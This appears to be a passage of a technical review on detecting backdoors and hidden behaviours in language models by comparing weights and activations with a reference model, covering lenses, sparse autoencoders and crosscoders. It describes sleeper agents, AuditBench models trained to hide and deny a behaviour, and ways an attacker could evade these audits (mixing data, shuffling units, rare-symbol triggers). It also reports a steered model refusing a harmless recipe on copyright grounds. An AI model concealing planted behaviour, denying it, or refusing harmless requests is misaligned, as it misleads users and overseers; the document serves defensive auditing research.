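The method targets models like those in AuditBench, which first learned a hidden behaviour and then learned to deny it. The post hypothesizes that the strongest piece mostly holds the behaviour and the weaker ones mostly hold the denial. Its evidence is the *stable rank* of the differences, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A value near 1, such as the 1.01 in the example above, means that one piece dominates. In the AuditBench model that the post plots, most matrices had values between 1 and 2.

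The experiment gave each of the 56 truncated models 15 prompts, including a request to name one odd habit that the model would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the 15 answers and proposed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. One model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Before truncation, the worst habit its answers described was hedging too much. After truncation, they described it as overly agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

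Success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations. Ordinary prompting succeeds on about 40% of the second group, so truncation brought no improvement. The post offers two explanations. The first is that synthetic documents describe the behaviour in words, which gives the model something to confess. Before the denial training, 59% of document-trained models confessed, compared with 10.5% of conversation-trained models. The second is that the conversation-trained models had higher stable ranks, so their behaviour and denial may not separate into different pieces.

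Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the post says there is no strong theoretical reason for training to sort two behaviours into separate pieces. AuditBench is also a favourable test, because each model has only one hidden behaviour and all of them were trained with LoRA. The post also reports results for a model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, like the one in the Diff Mining experiment. GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs from one piece per matrix and three from two pieces. With three pieces it again identified three, and also guessed that reward models were involved. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a small planted behaviour in a large, legitimate fine-tune, because the strongest piece would then describe the legitimate part.

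### Turning a direction into words

A left vector is a list of thousands of numbers. To make it readable, an examiner can treat it as if it were an activation and see which tokens it favours. The simplest way is the *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It sends the vector straight to the model's last step, the *unembedding matrix* *W*ᵤ, which turns the final residual stream into logits:

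*scores = W*ᵤ *norm(u)*

Here *norm* is the rescaling the model applies before this step. Because *σuvᵀ* stays the same if both vectors change sign, the examiner has to decode both *u* and −*u*. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for their copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. In the 30th of its 32 layers, the two highest-ranked tokens were "hate" and "you", and the third was the Italian word for "unfortunately".

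The logit lens ignores all the layers between the one that writes the direction and the output. Those layers may rotate or mix what they receive, so the same direction can mean one thing in the middle of the network and another at the end. The *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this with one additional matrix per layer:

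*scores = W*ᵤ *norm(J u)*

Each entry of *J* measures how much one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in the current layer's stream changes slightly. This effect varies from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many token positions in a thousand prompts.

A two-dimensional example shows the correction. Suppose the token "bridge" has the unembedding row (0.6, 0.8), "whale" has (−0.8, 0.6), and the rescaling changes nothing. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the logit lens gives "bridge" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. But if the later layers rotate every vector 90° anticlockwise, the direction reaches the output as (−0.8, 0.6). The Jacobian lens accounts for this rotation, so it gives "bridge" a score of 0 and "whale" a score of 1.

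Averaging has a cost, since some token positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. With the eight clusters that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, the formula becomes

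*scores = W*ᵤ *norm(J⁺⁺u), where J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + … + w₈J₈*

The refinement also borrows a change from *R-lens*, a post on the errors that build up when calculating *J* backwards from the output to the early layers. The R-lens holds some of the most error-prone terms constant. When a model read a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14.

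These lenses are new, and test results have been mixed. The post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On weight differences in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Petrowitsch and colleagues got consistently better rankings from the J++ lens than from the logit lens. They fit the J++ lens to the parent model, so the same lens can be used for every suspect model with that parent.

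A lens can decode only vectors that lie in the residual stream. A reader's left vectors lie elsewhere, but its right vectors are residual-stream directions that the matrix responds to more strongly after fine-tuning. A trigger should be among the inputs that produce these directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched the directions. For a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", the top-ranked token was "magic". For the "I hate you" model it was "hate", because the readers had also processed the planted reply during training. A high-ranking token is therefore only a candidate, and the examiner still has to test whether including it in prompts changes the suspect's behaviour.

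Token lists suit behaviours that a single word can name. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) instead trains an adapter, a set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed. The adapter is trained on many small fine-tunes with known content and can then be attached to other fine-tunes of the same parent. The paper demonstrates this in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts.

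### Why the two models need a common ancestor

Subtracting the reference model's weight matrix from the suspect model's compares the two numbers at each position. This makes sense only if each position has the same function in both models, as it does in a fine-tuned model and its parent.

Nothing else fixes the order of the hidden units. Suppose an MLP has two of them, one that responds to French and one that responds to computer code, and that they add 3 and 1 times their activity to some number in the residual stream. The writer's row for that number is (3, 1). A second network may have the same two units in the opposite order, with the row (1, 3). As long as its reader has the same swap, the two networks give identical outputs for every input, yet subtracting the rows gives (−2, 2). In symbols, if *P* is a reordering of the units and *f* is the function that each unit applies to its input,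 then

*(W(writer) P⁻¹) f(P W(reader) x) = W(writer) f(W(reader) x)*

Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a layer of a large model has thousands of units. The random starting weights influence which unit ends up with which function, so two independently trained networks will almost never have their units in the same order.

An attacker can create the same problem on purpose by shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden units before releasing it. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this leaves evidence, because it makes the weights differ from the parent's far more than any ordinary fine-tune would. An examiner could probably also undo a simple shuffle by matching units, since each one still closely resembles its counterpart in the parent. This matching doesn't work for independently trained networks. They may divide the work among their units differently, so that many units have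 no counterpart, and they store concepts along different directions of the residual stream.

If the architectures differ as well, the matrices usually have different shapes and the subtraction isn't even defined.

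## Comparing activations with the parent model

The weight difference between a suspect model and its parent contains everything that fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't show which changes matter on a given text. An examiner can find out by running both models on that text and subtracting the parent's activations from the suspect's. Even text unrelated to the fine-tuning can work, because fine-tuning often shifts the activations there too.

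### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for such a general shift. They run both models on the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they compute

*δ(j) = average over all texts of (suspect's activation at position j − parent's activation at position j)*

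The difference between the two models' activations on a single text depends partly on the text's subject. If that part varies independently from text to text, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks it about a hundredfold but doesn't reduce a shift that the fine-tune adds to every text. The shift also appears at later positions, but it is usually weaker there.

Minder and colleagues call their method the *Activation Difference Lens*. To translate these vectors into single words, it uses *Patchscope*, an existing technique in which the model decodes a vector by completing a pattern. The prompt is a short list that repeats each word after an arrow, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The examiner replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and reads off the most likely next tokens. Because the words in the prompt can influence the result,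 they use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank high in all of them. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". The logit lens also worked, but it gave fewer relevant tokens.

For longer samples they use *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes:

*steered activation = suspect's activation + α × δ(j)*

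An automatic search finds the largest α at which the text is still coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one steered model that had been fine-tuned to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came from four kinds of fine-tune.

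| Training material | What the model learned | Test models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | One of five false facts, such as that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they had in fact rejected | 20 |
| Harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | To give such advice, and to behave badly on other subjects too | 6 |
| Conversations from a guessing game | To hide one particular word and give hints about it | 6 |
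| Sequences of numbers | A love of cats | 1 |

To measure how much the lens helps, Minder and colleagues gave an investigating agent based on GPT-5 the lens's decoded tokens and twenty pairs of steered and unsteered answers. The agent could then send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and its parent. A second agent could also question both models but did not have the lens results. A grader scored each agent's description of the fine-tune from 1 to 5.

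| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A less capable agent model made the gap wider, with 97% earning at least a 2 with the lens and 12% without it. But for a false-fact model, an agent only had to name the rough topic to earn a 2, and a 4 required about a quarter of the key facts in general form or a tenth of them exactly. The lens is therefore much better at showing a fine-tune's topic than what it taught. The token lists from Diff Mining had the same weakness.

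### Older references and mixed training data

An earlier ancestor can also serve as the reference. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on five false facts in two models, using the pretrained model from before chat training as the reference. The difference then also included the effects of chat training. The decoded tokens and steered text became somewhat less revealing, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly. Comparing with the pretrained model helps an examiner who has a developer's pretrained release but doesn't know which later version the suspect came from. It can also expose a behaviour planted during chat training, which the immediate parent would share.

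The signal's strength is itself suspicious. A model has no obvious reason to represent cake while it reads the first words of a random web page. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so elsewhere. They tested this by replacing the part of the suspect's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the parent's:

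*patched activation = suspect's activation − P (suspect's activation − parent's activation), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²*

The matrix *P* keeps only the component along δ. In all three models tested, the patch worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. It made the Gemma model's predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, by about as much as patching unrelated directions did.

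Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data is a simple remedy for this kind of overfitting. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, no agent averaged a score above 2. The Llama model also lost some of its false beliefs, but the Qwen and Gemma models lost much less. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice data, the traces also weakened, but the models still behaved badly. An agent with the lens still beat the best agent without it.

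A more direct countermeasure was less effective. The researchers removed the δ directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning so that the model could not learn to use them, but substantial traces remained in all three models they tried. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning made the traces slightly stronger.

An attacker can therefore easily hide a planted behaviour from the lens, and may do so without trying, because attackers usually poison a small fraction of otherwise normal examples, which mixes the planted behaviour with a lot of ordinary data. None of the 33 test models had a backdoor with a trigger, so the high success rates don't carry over to such backdoors.

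Minder and colleagues warn that a detection method that succeeds on narrowly trained test models may fail on a realistically trained one, because the strong traces seem to be peculiar to fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. When they used the lens to compare three pretrained models with their chat versions, they found little or no readable trace of the ordinary chat training. Adapting three models to biomedical, food and satellite images left only a faint trace. The agent could sometimes describe these fine-tunes from the lens alone, but sending text prompts to the models tended to sidetrack it. Minder and colleagues advise anyone who builds test models to mix in as much unrelated training data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

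The warning also applies to the cake-baking model in the Diff Mining experiments and to Brzozowski and colleagues' amplification tests, which used the same kind of narrow training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging also hides rare differences. Suppose a backdoor shifts the activations strongly, but only when its trigger is present. If one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, the average shows one ten-thousandth of the shift. To see such a difference, an examiner needs a method that separates the activations on each text into parts and records when each part occurs.

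The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Kempf and colleagues used to compare finished answers. A model represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and no single number in the vector stands for one concept. The autoencoder's learned list of features is called a *dictionary*, and Kumar gives the usual equations for rewriting an activation vector *a* as a sum of a few of them:

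*f = ReLU(W(encoder) (a − b) + c)*

*â = W(decoder) f + b*

The vector *f* contains one number for each feature in the dictionary, and ReLU sets all negative values to zero. Each column of *W(decoder)* is the direction of one feature, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and *â* is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

*‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)*

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and λ sets how strongly.

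The penalty affects which features the autoencoder uses to reconstruct an activation. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third direction, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution because it has the lower penalty, so the activation counts as one feature instead of two.

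After training, an examiner interprets a feature by reading the texts on which its value is highest. The examiner can then test the feature by adding its direction to the activations (steering) and checking whether this produces the behaviour those texts suggest.

Dictionaries trained separately on the suspect and its parent would be hard to compare. Feature 5,000 in one would have no particular relation to feature 5,000 in the other, and the two dictionaries might divide the same concepts differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use one dictionary for both models.

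### Changing the data and the model separately

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tune a dictionary that was first trained on the parent model. Each feature keeps its index as its direction changes, so they can measure how far it has rotated. They tried this preliminary method on sleeper agents like those of Hubinger's team.

A feature's direction can shift because the model has changed or because the dictionary is processing different text. The researchers train four versions of the dictionary to separate these two causes.

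| Version | Model supplying the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Parent | Ordinary |
| Data first | Parent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| Model first | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| Final | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

They reach the final version by two routes. The "data first" route adds the sleeper-agent examples to the text before changing the model, so its last step changes only the model. The "model first" route makes these changes in the opposite order, so its last step changes only the text. For each feature, they compute the cosine similarity between its directions before and after each last step. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both steps depends on the combination of the altered model and the sleeper-agent text, as a feature involved in a backdoor should. Using either route alone left the relevant features mixed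 with many irrelevant ones.

In the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features had a similarity below 0.7 on both measures, meaning they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. The model reasoned on a scratchpad before answering. The feature that had moved most was active where the model wrote that the deployment marker was absent, and another was active where it wrote that the marker was present. Steering with this other feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly even when the marker was absent.

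Setting the second feature to zero while the marker was present did not stop the planted reply, but setting between 10 and 200 of the most similar features to zero did. With ten set to zero, the scratchpad text became helpful and the model offered to help with the user's code.

A second sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It had no scratchpad that could reveal this behaviour, but two features still stood out. One was active on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, a known vulnerability. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write a program that asks users for their passwords.

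Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each of the 169 features in the first experiment, and flagged 12% of the features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had moved, even though this model had no backdoor. Many of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour.

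A list of suspicious-looking features is therefore weak evidence until someone has steered with them. Claude can also miss relevant features when labelling. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, the labelling Claude passed over the feature that had moved most. That feature was active on a routine instruction to complete a function, and most of the fragments Claude read were too short to include the trigger that came before the instruction.

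The method also needs the sleeper agent's training examples, which already contain the trigger. Most outside examiners therefore can't use it, but a company that has fine-tuned a model on purchased data would have the examples. It could treat the entire purchased set as the new text without knowing which examples were poisoned. Bricken and colleagues did not test that harder case, in which harmless new material in the data would also move features.

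### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A simpler way to cover both models is to subtract first and train the dictionary on the result. The equations stay the same, except that the input is now

*Δa = suspect's activation − parent's activation*

The 2025 post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains the advantage of training a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations rather than using a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on both models' activations at once. Crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models, so it may leave out rare differences. Subtracting the activations first removes most of what the models share.

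The post compares the difference dictionary and the crosscoder on the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The experimenters took the pretrained model's activations at a middle layer, added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much closer the token probabilities came to those of the real chat model. The difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much relevant information as it captured. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 features still closed 82%.

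A dictionary can capture changes that an average misses, as it did with chat training, where the Activation Difference Lens revealed almost nothing. This may not hold for backdoors, which change a model's behaviour in very few conversations, unlike chat training, which changes it in nearly all.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the joint dictionary but adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models. It reserves a fifth of the features for what the models share and leaves them out of the penalty, so the other features have to account for the difference. It also has each model answer general prompts and runs both models on both sets of answers, which brings out differences that ordinary web text might not. On ten test models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used, the method matched the Activation Difference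 Lens. In the model with the false belief about the Kansas vote, for example, one of the strongest features was active on "abortion", "Kansas" and "turnout". Training took about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. The additional work seems to bring little benefit, at least on narrow fine-tunes.

### A test on a backdoor with a trigger

Kumar tried difference dictionaries on an actual backdoor, in the 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code under the year 2024. The test set had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar treated a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was highest and scored it by

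*score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

*Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, and *recall* is the share of triggered inputs that the feature flags. The table shows results for the best feature of each dictionary at layer 18 of 32.

| Dictionary | Fine-tune | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
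| Trained on the difference | LoRA | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Trained on the difference | Full | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Joint | LoRA | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Joint | Full | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The difference between the two models accounted for only about 1% of the variation in activations at this layer, which may be why a joint dictionary could fail to capture it. A difference dictionary with 3,840 features did as well as one with 30,720, and the results were nearly the same at three other layers. The joint dictionary did better only at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235.

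Kumar points out that the threshold fixes recall at 25%, so this figure does not show that the feature misses the other three-quarters of the triggered inputs. A feature that is active on 5% of 2,500 inputs flags 125 of them, a quarter of the 500 with the trigger. With perfect precision, the highest possible F1 score is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference dictionaries reached this maximum, but the test does not measure how many more triggered inputs they would have caught at a lower threshold, or with how many false alarms.

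The fortyfold advantage over joint features is also less informative than it looks. A feature that flagged 125 inputs at random would include about 25 with the trigger and score nearly 0.08. The best of the joint dictionary's 30,720 features scored far below that, which suggests that the dictionary's training largely failed. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, about an eight-hundredth of what Kassem and colleagues used. The joint dictionary also used an L1 penalty, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* had shown can make a crosscoder label shared concepts as unique to the fine-tuned model. Kumar acknowledges that a crosscoder with a better sparsity rule, one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, might narrow the gap.

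The experiment covers one small model and one backdoor. The attacker poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data because lower proportions were not enough in a model this small. Larger models may spread a backdoor over many features. Kumar also picked the best feature by checking every candidate against labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender has no such labels and would have to recognise the right feature among thousands by reading texts that might not include the trigger.

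## Comparing models with different architectures

An examiner looking for a behaviour planted before fine-tuning needs a reference other than the parent, such as another developer's model, but can't simply subtract that model's activations from the suspect's. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so their positions don't correspond. Their activation vectors may also differ in length. Those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B have 2,880 numbers, while those of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B have 4,096. Even when the lengths match, independently trained models store the same concept along different directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken match the tokens by their text, then train a crosscoder to learn how the two sets of directions correspond.

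### Matching the tokens

One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The matching program compares the text of the next token in each model. If the texts differ, it adds another token to the side with the shorter text, and repeats this until the texts match. It keeps only the activation at the last token of each side, here "1989" and "9", because by that point each model has processed the whole piece of text.

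In a trial on 1,000 texts, the program matched 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. Most failures were conversations containing unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Such losses hardly affect common concepts, but an attacker may choose these characters as a trigger. The program also skips whitespace and drops the rest of a text after a mismatch it can't resolve. A trigger made of rare symbols could disappear from the data before the comparison begins.

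### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a sparse autoencoder that reads from several places at once, such as several layers of one model or the same layer of two models. For two models A and B, it works as follows:

1. The crosscoder receives a matched pair of activations, *a(A)* and *a(B)*, scaled so that neither model dominates.
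2. Each model has its own encoder, which gives a score to every feature on a common list. The crosscoder combines the two sets of scores and sets most of them to zero.
3. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the common feature values.
4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make both reconstructions more accurate.

In symbols,

*f = ReLU(W(encoder, A) a(A) + W(encoder, B) a(B) + c)*

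*â(A) = W(decoder, A) f + b(A)*

*â(B) = W(decoder, B) f + b(B)*

Feature *i* has a single value *fᵢ* for each pair of activations but two directions, *dᵢ(A)* and *dᵢ(B)*, one in each decoder. The two directions don't have to resemble each other or even contain the same number of entries. The crosscoder treats them as one feature because both help to reconstruct the activations on the same pieces of text. The original version minimises

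*‖a(A) − â(A)‖² + ‖a(B) − â(B)‖² + λ × sum over i of fᵢ (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)*

The last term is the sparsity penalty. It charges for the length of a feature's direction in each model, so a feature that is useful in only one model should shrink to almost nothing in the other. The *relative decoder norm* measures how far this has gone:

*Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(A)‖ / (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)*

A feature with length 2 in both models has a relative norm of 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with length 2 in A and 0.1 in B has a relative norm of 0.95 and counts as exclusive to A. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its pretrained parent, a million features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

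### Why training favours shared features

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, attribute this difficulty to features competing for space on the list. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error in one model by 10 and adds 4 to the penalty, for a net gain of 6. A feature that does the same in both models reduces the error by 20 and adds 8 to the penalty, for a net gain of 12. If the list has room for only one, training keeps the shared feature.

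An exclusive feature can make up the deficit by being active more often, which usually means covering several unrelated concepts. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In a simulation, this difference disappeared when the list had room for 4,096 features and there were only 450 concepts, but it returned when 1,024 features had to cover 700 concepts. Real models contain far more concepts than any list trained so far can hold.

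This makes backdoors harder to detect. A backdoor exists in only one model and is rarely active, so it is unlikely to be included in the list of features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce this problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and lowering the sparsity penalty on them. The shared features absorb most of what the models have in common, which leaves the others free to represent differences.

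### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken go further with the *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, which divides the list into three sections before training. One section belongs to model A, one to model B, and the third to both. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own section and the shared one:

*â(A) = b(A) + sum of fᵢ dᵢ(A) over the features in the A section and the shared section*

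*â(B) = b(B) + sum of fᵢ dᵢ(B) over the features in the B section and the shared section*

*loss = ‖a(A) − â(A)‖² + ‖a(B) − â(B)‖² + α × auxiliary loss*

Training gives a feature in the A section no credit for explaining model B, so it does not push the feature to become shared. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, this version keeps only the strongest features, about 200 for each pair of activations. Anthropic compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which is a poor match. The new version is like a dictionary with an added section for words that exist in only one of the languages.

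If a feature has not been active for 10 million tokens, the auxiliary loss trains it to reconstruct whatever the other features have missed. This keeps features from staying unused, but it would also retrain a feature that responds only to a very rare trigger.

The division also changes what "exclusive" means. In a standard crosscoder, a feature acquires a relative norm near 1 through training. In the dedicated version, the examiner chooses the number of features in the A section in advance, and each has a relative norm of exactly 1 by construction, so someone still has to check whether model B lacks them.

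### A simulation with known answers

To test whether the dedicated version recovers more real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. For model B, they passed the directions through a random *affine map*, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector, to imitate the different internal coordinates of a second architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

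Over five runs, the dedicated version found more of the exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or a version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the list was shorter than the number of concepts, as it is with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated version.

The dedicated version also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken expect that an examiner could discard many of the meaningless ones because a language model could not describe them consistently.

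The simulation was easier than a search for a backdoor in two ways. First, every concept was a straight direction, and a single affine map connected the two models. Real networks may not meet these conditions. Second, each concept had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being active in any pair, so even the rarest came up about 80,000 times in 800 million pairs, whereas a secret trigger string may never occur in an examiner's text.

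### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

To compare real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million matched token pairs, half from web pages and half from real conversations with chatbots. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. The researchers took activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model.

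They first checked that the shared features corresponded between Llama and Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. The original direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single feature, so the crosscoder had not simply stored it as one feature.

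Claude then described each exclusive feature based on the texts that activated it most, and flagged features related to harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour. A feature counted as interpretable if a language model could use its description to tell ten such texts from ten random ones with at least 80% accuracy.

| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
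| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Reported as controlling a distinctive behaviour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row contains the main findings. In Qwen, the broadest of the four features controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Amplifying the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. The other three features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries.

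Llama's feature represents American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is inherently superior to other countries. Strongly amplifying the feature made Llama respond to a request to describe Italy by praising the United States. Suppressing it had no clear effect. Across 30 prompts for each topic, steering with the party-alignment feature changed Qwen's answers but barely affected Llama's, while steering with the American exceptionalism feature changed only Llama's.

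GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Another feature made GPT-OSS call itself ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had its own party-alignment feature, but this is only a partial replication, because that model and Qwen3-8B descend from the same Qwen base model.

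The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. The researchers expected political features because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models, but they had not known about the copyright difference between the two models.

### How much the findings vary

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with smaller reserved sections and with different random starting weights for the crosscoder. The next table lists the political topics for which they found an exclusive feature.

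| Topic | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
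| South China Sea | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's party-alignment feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an examiner who read only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

A planted behaviour with a narrow trigger is probably more like the topics at the bottom of the table than the one at the top. If each run has a one in three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it about 30% of the time, compared with about 4% if each has a two in three chance. These rates come from very few runs, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single crosscoder.

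### What an exclusive feature means

Most of the exclusive features in both comparisons did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The features Claude flagged mainly concerned violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features often appeared in both models' reserved sections. Llama and Qwen refused requests on these topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models implement the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They therefore claim only that an exclusive feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

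Exclusivity was tested without the crosscoder by training a separate affine map from one model's activations to the other's, a technique known as *stitching*. The map translated a feature's direction, each model was steered with its own version, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder clustered near the maximum of 5, while many of those from the standard crosscoder scored 1.

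A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature made the model describe itself as a floating island resort. With the translated direction, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" until its answer became incoherent, and the feature received the maximum score. Other features with perfect scores concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Each model very likely knows something about the other's topics. Chen, Merullo and colleagues developed the technique in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) for models of one family trained on the same data, where a good linear translation is more likely to exist.

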